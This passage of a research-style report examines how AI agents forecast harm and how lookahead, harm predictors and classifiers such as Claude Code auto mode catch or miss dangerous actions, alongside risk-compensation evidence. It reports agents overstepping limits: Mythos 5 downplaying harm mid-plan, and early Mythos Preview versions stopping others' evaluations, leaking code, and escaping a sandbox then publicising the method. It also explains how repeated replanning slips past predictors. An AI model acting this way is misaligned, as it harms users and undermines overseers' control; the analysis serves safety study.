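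The models had more trouble in a strategy game with five competing civilisations. Lee and colleagues told them one true fact about the game's future and asked them to revise an earlier forecast. When the fact made a substantial difference, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 per cent of the time. But the models moved their forecasts by the wrong amount, and on average the revised forecasts were no better than the originals.

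An agent with this weakness might know that deleting a folder raises the chance of a loss but have little idea by how much. It needs a rough estimate of the increase to decide whether to stop. The results may understate what the models can do, since Lee and colleagues used the lowest reasoning settings available.

These were general-purpose models, so the results don't show whether forecast training would help. Both Turtel and colleagues and Chandak and colleagues trained models to forecast but didn't test how the models behave as agents. The closest test was a simulated trading exercise in which Turtel and colleagues' model would have made $52 in profit, compared with $39 for o1. But a fixed rule placed the bets, so the model didn't decide whether a risk was worth taking. Zhang and colleagues found that the training described earlier, in predicting an agent's own actions, raised task success,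 but they didn't measure harm.

Researchers could test this directly at fairly low cost, because Chandak and colleagues' trained model and the original Qwen model are both public. They could ask both models to predict what a set of commands would do in a sandbox, then give them tasks in which a careless command destroys something. If the trained model predicted damage better but caused just as much, the remaining problem would be how it weighs its predictions or acts on them. Models this small are weak agents, so the test would be worth repeating with larger ones.

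Training a model to forecast may do little for its judgment about its own actions. A model forecasting an election isn't rewarded for a particular candidate winning, whereas an agent in the middle of a task has been trained to finish it. Mythos 5 became less willing to admit possible harm as it committed to its plan, and ordinary forecasting questions don't put a model under that pressure. Developers could instead interrupt agents during simulated tasks, ask what their next action will do, and reward accurate answers. An agent might still learn to forecast honestly when asked but ignore the forecast when it acts.

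### Rare catastrophes

The Brier score barely penalises an agent for underestimating a small probability, even by a large factor. Suppose an action has a 1 per cent chance of wrecking a network, and an agent puts the chance at 0.01 per cent. This hundredfold error worsens the agent's score by about 0.0001 points on average, the same as saying 50 per cent when the true chance is 51. Training on this score would therefore give the agent almost no incentive to correct the error.

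A logarithmic score suits this purpose better. It penalises a forecast according to the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, so it penalises the same mistake about 180 times as heavily as the one about the coin toss. Lee and colleagues used this kind of score for rare events.

But no way of scoring forecasts can make up for a lack of events to learn from. If every one of Chandak and colleagues' 52,000 training questions had been about an event with a 1 in 10,000 chance, about five of those events would have happened. Five cases are enough to teach a model that such events are rare, but not which warning signs to look for.

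Simulations can produce more cases. Lee and colleagues ran 15 cities in an open-source version of SimCity and collected 940 questions about events with a chance of 5 per cent or less. The true chance averaged 1.5 per cent, but the models' average forecasts ranged from 5 to 30 per cent. More capable models overestimated less, but none did better than a forecaster who said 5 per cent every time. An agent with this bias would often interrupt people about dangers that rarely materialise.

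More capability doesn't always help with unusual events. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, asked models to forecast quantities that grow faster and faster until something stops them, such as epidemics and house prices in a bubble. The models gave a central estimate and a range of possible values. More capable models did worse, mainly because they extrapolated the growth too far. When forecasting Brazilian inflation in the 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but still gave central estimates about seven million times too high.

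In the strategy game, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions, which hid this failure. A benchmark with only yes-or-no questions could therefore miss a serious weakness in predicting how much something will change. The pattern isn't settled, though. In later tests with the same game, Lee and colleagues found that more capable models gave better ranges at every time horizon.

Even the best forecasters struggle to predict unprecedented events. Alexander writes that top human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5 per cent chance that by the end of the year AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of a famous set of mathematics problems.

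Simulations can miss rare events. An event with a 1 in 10,000 chance has about a 90 per cent chance of not appearing in 1,000 replays, so its measured probability would usually be zero. Simulations also contain only the disasters their designers thought of. For example, an exercise could have taught Mythos 5 that security companies' scanners might install its malicious package, but only if the designers had thought to include the scanners.

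## Whether lookahead and harm predictors make agents safer

Developers can add a step that forecasts the results of an agent's planned action before the agent takes it, without waiting for training to improve the agent's judgment. One way is lookahead, which means simulating possible actions before choosing one. Another is a harm predictor, a trained model that estimates the chance that a proposed action causes harm, so that software can block the action if the estimate is too high. So far lookahead has mainly made agents more capable. Harm predictors have reduced harm in tests, though they have sometimes stopped useful work as well.

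### Lookahead and task success

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, introduced WebDreamer, a system for agents that use websites. Earlier agents had explored websites by trying a path and going back if it failed, but an agent can't go back after submitting an order. WebDreamer tries the paths in simulation instead:

1. A language model proposes several actions and drops any that look irrelevant.
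2. A world model, which can be the same language model, describes what each action would change on the page.
3. A language model scores each simulated result as 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on track and 0 if it is wrong. The system averages several scores for each action.
4. The agent takes the action with the highest score, looks at the real page and starts again.

This is the planning rule from earlier, except that value measures only progress on the task, so the score doesn't penalize an action that finishes the task but causes damage.

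With GPT-4o as the world model, WebDreamer raised success rates from 17.6 to 23.6 per cent on one benchmark, from 26 to 37 per cent on another and from 20.2 to 25 per cent on a third. Ranking the actions without simulating them helped much less. Gu and colleagues did not measure harm, but WebDreamer probably avoids some accidents, because it took about 4 to 5 real steps per task, while an agent exploring by trial and error took 10 to 14.

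Better simulation doesn't guarantee even these gains. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on playing games, navigating rooms and moving objects with a robot arm. The models could try any action in an exact copy of the environment before taking it. With this simulator, their average success rates changed by between −8 and +2 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick used the simulator in almost every task, and its success rate fell from 35 to 27 per cent. When the researchers forced models to simulate before acting, the results got worse still.

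Some agents kept simulating without making progress, and others misread what they saw. Many used the simulator only to confirm the action they already favoured, so Qian and colleagues suggest having agents simulate several different guesses and compare them. The models are old, and newer ones may handle a simulator better. But these agents often did no better even with accurate predictions, which suggests that a better world model may not be enough.

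### Giving harm its own score

Lookahead can reduce harm directly only if the system scores the simulated results for harm. Robotics researchers do this with constrained reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives a reward for progress and a separate cost for damage, such as hitting an obstacle. If *J*ᵣ is the expected total reward, *J*꜀ the expected total cost and *d* the most cost the developer will accept, training tries to:

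maximise *J*ᵣ subject to *J*꜀ ≤ *d*

A safety critic is a model that estimates how much harm will follow from a situation or action. It lets the agent react to a likely crash before it happens.

*SafeDreamer* (2023) combines this method with lookahead. The system learns a world model, simulates sequences of actions inside it, and trains one critic to estimate reward and another to estimate cost. A multiplier, λ, sets the balance between them, and methods of this kind maximise:

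*J*ᵣ − λ(*J*꜀ − *d*)

The multiplier, λ, does the same job as the weight on damage in the two-plan example, but training adjusts it automatically. λ rises while the agent exceeds the damage limit, which makes damage count for more, and falls once the agent is safely below the limit. The developer therefore decides how much damage is acceptable without having to guess the weight that will achieve it. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) uses a similar method for self-driving cars. Its world model learns from recorded driving and simulates what happens next, with safety estimates, so the system can practise without causing new crashes.

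The method suits frequent, measurable damage better than rare disasters, because a limit on average cost counts many small accidents the same as one enormous one. The critic also needs examples of damage to learn from. SafeDreamer starts by collecting data from random actions, which is acceptable for a simulated robot but not for an agent on a company's servers.

### Guardrails that look ahead

A guardrail is a separate check on what an agent does. Most guardrails judge an action by how it looks now and can miss damage that appears later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that upgrades a computer's main copy of the programming language Python to get one project running. The upgrade looks harmless, but the computer's own services depend on the old version, and repairing them may mean reinstalling the whole system.

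SafePred asks a language model to predict the immediate result of an action and its later consequences, and to list any safety rules they would break. A formula turns the list into a risk score *r*(*a*), and the action may run only if:

*r*(*a*) ≤ τ

where τ is a fixed limit. If the action fails, the model explains the danger and the agent revises its plan. On OS-Harm, a benchmark for agents that operate computers, the share of tasks in which the agent followed the safety rules rose from 87 to 99 per cent. Task success rose from 22 to 35 per cent.

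These figures overstate the evidence about delayed harm. On tasks with delayed risks, compliance rose from 93.2 to 100 per cent. Those percentages would fit a set of 44 tasks, which would mean the whole gain came from three tasks. The predictor's quality also matters. Weaker models often mistook reasonable exploration for danger, and with one of them the agent's success rate fell to 19 per cent, lower than with no guardrail.

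*SeerGuard* (2026) applies a similar check to agents that operate phones. In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) went further by training a model, Vanguard, specifically to foresee harm. They created 75,180 examples by generating simulated agent sessions and cutting them off at important decisions. Vanguard reads a session up to the cut, summarizes what will probably happen next, and then judges whether the session is safe. Training rewards the summary partly for matching what happened after the cut and partly for leading to a correct judgment.

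Across four benchmarks, Vanguard reduced the average rate of unsafe outcomes from 39.7 to 7.1 per cent. On the one benchmark that also measured ordinary work, the agent's success rate stayed at 68 per cent. Many of the tests involve deliberate attacks, so they don't measure recklessness alone. Xiong and colleagues also tested altered versions of the model on three of the benchmarks, so readers can see how much the forecast contributed.

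| Guardrail | Average rate of unsafe outcomes |
|---|---|
| None | 43.2% |
| Vanguard trained without forecasting | 14.9% |
| Vanguard | 7.2% |
| Vanguard given the true future | 5.2% |

Judging the session without a forecast prevented most of the harm, and adding forecasts halved the rest. Perfect forecasts would have removed only another two percentage points, so most of the remaining failures had causes other than poor prediction. An accurate summary can still leave out the one fact that matters for safety. When training rewarded the summaries only for accuracy, Vanguard did about as badly as it did without forecasting, and the agent's success at ordinary work fell to 35 per cent.

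*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the newest and most sceptical study. It tested four agent models on digital office work and simulated household tasks. The agents worked with no forecasts, with forecasts they could request, or with a compulsory check that could block an action.

Optional forecasts changed the safety score for office work by −3.4 to +2.6 points. The compulsory check raised that score for all four models, by 2.7 to 10 points, but one model's completion score fell by 8.4 points. In the household tasks, only one of the four models completed more tasks safely with the check. The check also used about six times as many tokens for office work and three times as many for household tasks.

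Zhao and colleagues then altered the feedback that one of the agents received, to find out whether the content of the forecasts mattered.

| Feedback to the agent | Safety score | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Real result from a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Reversed forecasts produced the highest safety score because the agent got almost nothing done. Irrelevant text also beat real forecasts on safety, so some of the benefit seems to come from interrupting the agent and making it try again. Real forecasts still have a clear advantage, since they raised safety by 8 points and lowered completion by only about 1 point. Safety scores alone would not have shown this advantage, which is a good reason to distrust any guardrail whose developer reports only how much harm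 it stopped.

### A predictor without goals

An agent that forecasts its own actions may distort the forecast to suit its plan, as Mythos 5 did in the hacking exercise. One solution is to get the forecast from a system that has no plan. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. The Scientist AI could check every action that an agent proposes, and block or replace the dangerous ones. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, who work on the design, divide agency into means of acting, pursuit of goals, and intelligence. They want to increase intelligence while limiting the other two.

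*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) supplies a blocking rule. The predictor keeps several theories of how the world works, each with a probability based on the evidence so far. It then blocks action *a* if any plausible theory puts the chance of harm above a limit *C*:

block *a* if max over plausible theories *T* of P(harm | *a*, *T*) > *C*

Suppose the predictor assigns a 90 per cent probability to an old folder holding temporary files and a 10 per cent probability to it being the company's only backup. Deleting the folder has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm in the first case and a 50 per cent chance in the second. The weighted average is about 5 per cent, so a rule that used the average with a limit of 10 per cent would allow the deletion. The cautious rule uses the highest estimate, 50 per cent, and blocks it.

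The result depends on which theories count as plausible. If the predictor ignored every theory with a probability below 20 per cent, it would consider only the theory that the files are temporary, and would allow the deletion. The paper reports the same problem in a simple simulated game in which some choices could kill the agent. When the predictor dropped unlikely theories too readily, it usually underestimated the danger of harmful choices.

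The paper also gives a guarantee. If α is the cutoff for plausibility and P(*T*\*) is the probability the predictor gave to the true theory at the start, its highest estimate will be at least the true chance of harm with a probability of at least:

1 − α / P(*T*\*)

With the cutoff α at 1 per cent and a starting probability of 10 per cent, the guarantee holds at least 90 per cent of the time. If the starting probability is only 1 per cent, that minimum falls to zero. A predictor that weighs thousands of theories about a company's files will give most of them very low starting probabilities, so it needs a very low cutoff. Many far-fetched theories in which an ordinary action is dangerous will then count, and the predictor will block a lot of useful work.

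Results since then have been theoretical. In July 2026, Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes as a mathematical framework for an AI system that makes honest predictions without goals of its own. In November, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, researchers were still building the system. Nobody has yet shown how often such a guardrail would catch a reckless agent, or how much useful work it would block.

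According to the 2025 proposal, a guardrail might not guarantee safety if the agent hides its goals or behaviour. This is less of a problem with reckless agents, which usually have nothing to hide. The main difficulty would be giving the predictor enough information about the company to tell a forgotten backup from unneeded files.

### Ten thousand false alarms

Even a very accurate predictor will raise mostly false alarms if harmful actions are rare. Suppose agents take a million actions, 100 of which are harmful, and a predictor catches 95 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It catches 95 harmful actions and misses 5, but it also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alarms is real.

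In general, if *b* is the share of actions that are harmful, *s* the share of harmful actions the predictor catches, and *f* the share of harmless actions it flags, then:

P(harmful | alarm) = *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

When *b* is tiny, reducing *f* raises the share of alarms that are real far more than increasing *s* does. Catching all 100 harmful actions would barely change it, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise it to nearly 9 per cent.

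Overall accuracy is almost useless here, because a predictor that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99 per cent of the time. Zhao and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in seven prediction models, some of which were fairly accurate but missed many of the risky cases.

Developers can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold. Anthropic's figures for its coding agent, Claude Code, show this trade. In the agent's "auto mode", a classifier reviews actions that could do damage, so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a quick first stage and for the full system, which rechecks whatever the first stage flags. The table applies those rates to the same million actions. The last row shows an invented predictor with a much higher threshold.

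| Predictor | Harmful actions stopped | Missed | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 95 | 5 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Auto mode, first stage only | 93 | 7 | 84,992 | 0.1% |
| Auto mode, full system | 83 | 17 | 4,000 | 2.0% |
| High threshold | 80 | 20 | 100 | 44% |

The best threshold depends on what each mistake costs. If stopping a harmless action costs *B* and letting a harmful one through costs *H*, the predictor should block whenever its estimate of the chance of harm is above:

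*B* / (*B* + *H*)

If an interruption counts as a loss of 1 unit and a lost file as 20, the threshold is about 5 per cent. If the loss of a whole network counts as 10,000, the threshold is 0.01 per cent, the same as the average risk of an action in the example. A single threshold would therefore be either too strict for small losses or too lax for large ones. In the original example, the alarms are worth having overall if a harmful action is more than about 105 times as bad as an interruption.

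That calculation assumes people stay attentive. If someone spends 30 seconds on each of the 10,094 alarms, reviewing them takes about 84 hours, or 53 minutes for every harmful action stopped. Longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted by a false alarm. An agent that takes 200 actions, each with a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, has an 87 per cent chance of at least one. Even at auto mode's rate of 0.4 per cent, the chance would be 55 per cent if all 200 actions went to the classifier.

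People respond to constant permission requests by approving them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. The company also paid 1,053 professional testers to use Claude Code, and replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6 per cent of these commands, and the rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

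If reviewers paid as little attention to a predictor's alarms as to routine prompts, they would stop only about 13 of the 95 harmful actions it caught. They might take alarms more seriously, but perhaps not after the first few hundred false ones. Automatic blocking avoids this problem. A blocked agent can look for a safer route, so most false alarms use a little computing time and don't need a reviewer.

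Developers can also send fewer harmless actions to the predictor. If a simple rule excludes 900,000 actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, the same predictor raises 999 false alarms instead of 9,999 and still catches 95 harmful actions. Auto mode skips such actions.

### How well auto mode works

The classifier in auto mode stopped 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that Anthropic showed to its testers, more than six times as many as the testers did. This is strong evidence that a harm predictor can beat a distracted person, but weaker evidence of how it compares with careful reviewers or handles dangers that aren't obvious.

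The test closest to ordinary recklessness used 52 real cases, collected by Anthropic, in which Claude had attempted something dangerous that went beyond what the user wanted. The full system missed 17 per cent of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. It missed 5.7 per cent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent is more certain, because it comes from 10,000 actions during normal work at the company.

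These rates are for an earlier version. Anthropic has since worked with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which tested the classifier with artificial attacks. After improvements, the share it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an independent test that gave a much worse result. The testers wrote 128 scenarios that varied factors such as how much an action would affect and how risky it was. Over 253 actions, auto mode missed 81 per cent of those that went too far and blocked 19.8 per cent of the acceptable ones. Hard scenarios should produce more errors than everyday work, and another Claude model did most of the marking. Still, the gap between 17 and 81 per cent shows that an error rate measured on one mix of tasks is a poor guide to the rate on another.

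Anthropic also looked for harm in real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval. The lower rate is encouraging, but people chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

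### Why predictors miss harm

A predictor may have the same blind spots as the agent it checks. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 harmful actions, recognises the danger in 900 and proposes the other 100. A predictor built from the same model misses 50 of the 1,000, so it would catch 95 per cent in a test on all 1,000. But if those 50 are among the 100 that the agent proposes, the predictor catches only half of the harmful actions that reach it.

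Using a different model as the predictor should help, though by default Zhao and colleagues used the same model as both agent and predictor. When they paired one of the agents with predictors from other companies, the check still made the agent safer but reduced the number of tasks it completed. Even a fresh copy of the same model can help if the agent errs because it is committed to its task, as with Mythos 5, rather than out of ignorance.

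Blocking dangerous plans gives less protection when the agent can keep proposing new ones. If a predictor wrongly passes 5 per cent of dangerous plans, an agent that proposes one has a 5 per cent chance of carrying it out. If the agent responds to each refusal with a new and equally dangerous plan, and the predictor's errors are independent, the chance that one gets through rises to 64 per cent over 20 attempts. This can happen without the agent intending it, because the predictor blocks the dangerous plans it rates correctly and passes those it underrates.

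Training can turn this accident into a habit if it rewards the agent for getting plans past the predictor. Developers can limit the number of attempts and keep updating the predictor with examples of the agent's current behavior. They can also keep a second predictor out of training and use it to measure how much harm the first one has started to miss.

Forecasts become less reliable the further ahead they reach. If a world model predicts each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, and one error spoils everything after it, a ten-step forecast is right only about 60 per cent of the time. WebDreamer worked best when it simulated a single step. With two or three, it began to predict buttons that would not be on the page, and every plan started to look reasonable. Zhao and colleagues also found that several models missed many more risks beyond the first step. SafePred tries to avoid this by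 predicting directly what an action could lead to, without simulating the steps in between. That may work for a known danger such as upgrading Python, but not for one that depends on exactly what happens along the way.

The worst events are also the ones missing from the training data. Gu and colleagues removed potentially harmful data before training a small world model on more than 3.1 million interactions with websites. This was a sensible precaution, but it may have removed examples a safety system would need. *Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) describes a system that learns from its own experience, and reports that the system's foresight was limited when the relevant kind of event was too rare.

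Simulated disasters can fill part of the gap, as they did for Vanguard, but they make the predictor overestimate how common harm is. More than half of Vanguard's training examples were unsafe or potentially unsafe, whereas only 1 action in 10,000 is harmful in the example above. A developer who trains on such data has to correct the predictor's probabilities before comparing them with a threshold, or the predictor may raise far too many alarms.

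### Restraint without much extra power

The designs differ in how much they add to an agent's abilities. The table compares each one with the same agents working without it.

| Design | Task success | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lookahead scored on the task (WebDreamer) | Up 4.8 to 11 points | Not measured |
| Optional exact simulator (Qian and colleagues) | Down 8 to up 2 points | Not measured |
| Blocking with advice (SafePred on OS-Harm) | Up from 22% to 35% | Rule-breaking down from 13% to 1% |
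| Forecast, then block (Vanguard) | Unchanged at 68% | Unsafe outcomes down from 39.7% to 7.1% |
| Compulsory check on office work (Zhao and colleagues) | Down 8.4 to up 0.1 points | Safety score up 2.7 to 10 points |

Predictors that mainly block actions offer the most restraint for the least added capability. In SafePred, the guardrail also gives advice, and the agent became both safer and much more capable. When Chen and colleagues removed the warnings about individual steps, the agent still followed the rules in every task with a delayed risk, but its success rate on those tasks fell to 15.9 per cent, compared with 22.7 per cent with no guardrail. Someone worried about spillover into capability might accept that loss, but a company selling the agent probably wouldn't.

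A Scientist AI used only as a guardrail should also add little power. But Bengio's *Introducing LawZero* describes plans to use it to speed up scientific research and to explore whether it could be a foundation for safe agents. Those agents might be more careful than today's, but the work would add power as well as restraint.

Developers can also reduce how much anyone has to predict. Before an agent deletes a folder, software could copy it to cheap storage on another machine and keep it there for a year. This frees the same amount of space on the server without requiring any new skill from the agent. The company can recover its customer records even if the agent and the predictor both misclassified them as temporary files. This won't work for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending private data to a stranger, so a harm predictor is most useful for those actions and should have its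 lowest threshold there.

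## Whether better forecasts lead to bolder action

A harm predictor that halves the accident rate will halve the damage only if people keep using agents as before. They may instead give a safer agent harder tasks, wider access and less supervision. Researchers have argued for about fifty years over whether drivers take more risks in safer cars, and they have better data than anyone yet has on AI.

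### Drivers in safer cars

Risk compensation theory holds that people "use up" added safety by taking riskier actions, as Hedlund put it in a lecture on injury prevention. The economist Sam Peltzman made the theory famous in 1975 with a study of American accident records from 1947 to 1972. According to Vrolix's *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (2006), Peltzman concluded that the car safety rules of the 1960s had not lowered the road death rate, that property-damage accidents had become more common, and that the burden of accidents had shifted from drivers towards pedestrians.

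Peltzman explained this by assuming that drivers accept some danger in exchange for speed and thrills. A safer car makes fast driving less dangerous, so drivers do more of it. If safer cars halve a driver's chance of dying in any given crash, and drivers respond by crashing 20 per cent more often, driver deaths still fall by 40 per cent. But pedestrians, who aren't protected by a driver's seat belt, face 20 per cent more crashes. The theory doesn't predict how large the drivers' response will be.

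The psychologist Gerald Wilde predicted that safety devices have no lasting effect unless people come to want less risk. Under his theory of risk homeostasis, people compare the risk they feel with the risk they are willing to accept, and adjust their behaviour until the two match. His supporters cite Sweden's switch to driving on the right in 1967. Driving felt more dangerous, people took more care, and deaths and injuries fell sharply, but accident rates returned to their old level within a year. This shows that people respond to danger they can feel, but it is weak evidence that every safety device fails. Vrolix also notes that Wilde never explained how to measure the level of risk people want.

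*Give PrEP a chance*, a paper about drugs that prevent HIV infection, reports that later work proved Peltzman's results wrong. Anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard, provide a better test. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with and without these brakes, so that careful drivers couldn't choose the safer cars. They identified six ways drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer.

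American crash records at first seemed to fit Wilde's theory. Cars with anti-lock brakes had 24 per cent fewer fatal collisions with other vehicles on wet roads, but 28 per cent more fatal crashes in which the car ran off the road by itself. To see whether faster driving explained the extra crashes, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001), in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, measured the speeds of passing cars in Ohio and used their number plates to find out which had anti-lock brakes. Those cars were slightly faster at every site, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. By then, a study that included newer cars had found that the brakes seemed to prevent run-off-road crashes too.

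On a closed test course, by contrast, drivers who had learned the benefits of anti-lock brakes from researchers and practised using them drove faster and braked later than a control group with ordinary brakes. A telephone survey in the same research programme suggests why ordinary drivers might not do this. Many didn't know what anti-lock brakes did or whether their own car had them, so they couldn't deliberately use the extra protection to take more risks.

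Compensation also varies from person to person. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* used a year of national records from Israel and found more speeding tickets among drivers whose cars had certain safety systems. After the researchers accounted for parking tickets, the link held only for drivers who also had parking tickets, which suggests that people prone to breaking rules compensate most. This is a correlation, and people who drive a lot may both buy more safety equipment and get more tickets.

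The evidence suggests that people offset part of a safety device's benefit by taking more risk, and that the size of this offset varies by person and device. It tends to be small when people don't notice the protection or have little to gain from more risk. This makes AI agents a worrying case, because their owners notice their reliability every day and have much to gain from an agent that can do more.

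### The seasoned mountain guide

Anthropic described something similar when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It had tested how often the model did damage to finish a job. In each test, the model took over a half-finished task in a simulated business system, under time pressure and with nobody to ask. The task was hard to complete without side effects. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview took destructive action in 0.3 per cent of cases and was ineffective in another 0.5 per cent, for example because it gave up without looking properly for a safe solution. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and an early version of Mythos Preview all did worse on both measures.

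Anthropic also used the resampling method described earlier, starting just before a model took a destructive action. Mythos Preview again behaved less destructively than Opus 4.6, though the size of the gap depended heavily on which model's sessions the testers used.

Yet Anthropic thought this model probably posed the greatest risk from misaligned behaviour of any it had released. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company explained this by comparing the model to an experienced mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but still put clients in greater danger, because clients hire experienced guides for harder climbs and those guides can take them to more remote places.

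During internal use, Anthropic saw a few dozen significant incidents. When a researcher asked an early version of a model to stop one evaluation on a shared server, it stopped every similar evaluation, including other people's, despite warnings to be careful. Another early version published a colleague's internal code on a public website. In a planned test, a simulated user told the model to escape from a sandbox and message the researcher in charge. It did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked. A less capable model might have been just as careless but would probably have failed to escape.

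All the severe incidents involved early versions of Mythos Preview, though even these were less prone to unwanted actions than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the rise in incidents mainly to wider use of the model, and to a lesser extent to worse behaviour in some early versions. Staff had come to trust the model, so they gave it more access and checked on it less often.

Anthropic gave three reasons why a more capable model can be more dangerous. It can do more harm when it misbehaves, its methods are harder for an ordinary user to follow, and people have an incentive to supervise it less closely. Only the last is risk compensation, and even then people may have been responding more to the model's skill than to its care. Similarly, clients hire an experienced mountain guide for the guide's climbing skill, and many would do so even if the guide were no more careful than a novice.

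Why owners give agents more freedom matters for the proposal to advance judgment first. If they do it because the agents are skilled, they will do so whether or not the agents' judgment improves, and better judgment will reduce the harm. Better judgment can backfire only to the extent that it leads owners to give agents more freedom. The Mythos Preview case can't show how large that effect is, because skill and care improved together.

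In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) object to the comparison because a climber chooses the mountain, whereas they argue that most people will depend on AI as passengers depend on an aircraft. Their objection concerns who bears the risk and doesn't challenge Anthropic's reasoning about skill and danger. The customers whose records were deleted had no say in the company's decision to use the agent, just as Peltzman's pedestrians had no say in the purchase of seat belts.

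### How habits change with trust

People give agents more freedom as they gain experience with them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. New users of Claude Code let it act without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent.

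These experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent stops or someone interrupts it.) Instead of approving each step, they seem to watch the agent and step in. This can be a sensible way to supervise routine work, but it can't stop a destructive command that takes effect before anyone reacts.

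The longest stretches of independent work nearly doubled in about three months, from under 25 minutes to over 45. They didn't jump when new models came out, so Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed alongside better models. At Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

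People also supervised harder work less. Among developers who connect their own software to Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. One reason is that approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. The stakes were mostly low, since only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared to be irreversible.

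These figures don't prove that experience makes people bolder. Users who stay for 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and some users probably just took a while to change a default setting that required approval for everything. The data also cover only one company's models.

By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, according to Anthropic. Boredom may explain much of this. Users approved nearly all individual actions but rejected 39 per cent of the agent's plans, so they were still willing to disagree when the decision looked important. Anthropic calls the habit of approving without reading "approval fatigue". It isn't risk compensation, because it would occur even if agents never became safer, but it leaves agents just as poorly supervised.

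People can also trust an agent more than the evidence supports. Vrolix describes Klebelsberg's model, in which roads become more dangerous when drivers' sense of safety grows faster than their actual safety. Someone who has used an agent for 750 sessions without a disaster may feel very safe. But by the rule used earlier for tests without a failure, that record only makes it unlikely that disasters happen more than about once in 250 sessions. If one session in 1,000 destroyed something irreplaceable, almost half of the people with 750 sessions would not have experienced it.

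### Agents with an allowance of risk

An agent could compensate by itself if its developer gave it a fixed limit on risk. Suppose it chooses the plan most likely to succeed among those with less than a 5 per cent chance of causing damage. To allow for error, it applies the limit to the top of its estimated range for that chance.

| Plan | Chance of success | True chance of damage | Rough forecast | Precise forecast |
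|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70% | 1% | 0–4% | 0.5–1.5% |
| Bold | 90% | 4% | 1–7% | 3.5–4.5% |

With the rough forecast, the agent rules out the bold plan because the risk could be as high as 7 per cent. The precise forecast puts the risk within the agent's limit, so the agent switches to the bold plan. The chance of damage quadruples, although the forecast has improved and the agent has obeyed its limit both times.

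Better forecasts would make an overconfident agent more cautious. If it had been accepting plans with a 12 per cent risk because it rated them at 4 per cent, more accurate estimates would lead it to reject them. The reckless agents described earlier mostly gave danger too little attention, so better forecasts are more likely to restrain than embolden them, provided they act on what they foresee. Bolder behaviour is a greater risk with an agent that already stays well within its limit.

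Some training methods work much like Wilde's thermostat. In the constrained reinforcement learning described earlier, the weight on damage falls whenever the agent is safely below its limit. If riskier behaviour earns more reward, training will push the agent back towards the limit each time its foresight improves. It is debatable whether drivers have a target level of risk, but here the developer sets one explicitly and can lower it.

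Another remedy is to penalize the agent for all damage, including damage within the limit, by scoring plans as in the earlier two-plan example. With a weight of 10 on damage, the cautious plan scores 0.60 and the bold one 0.50, so the agent stays with the cautious plan however precise its forecasts become. With a weight of 5, the agent would prefer the bold plan, by 0.70 to 0.65. The remedy therefore works only if the developer sets the weight high enough.

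### When fewer accidents do more damage

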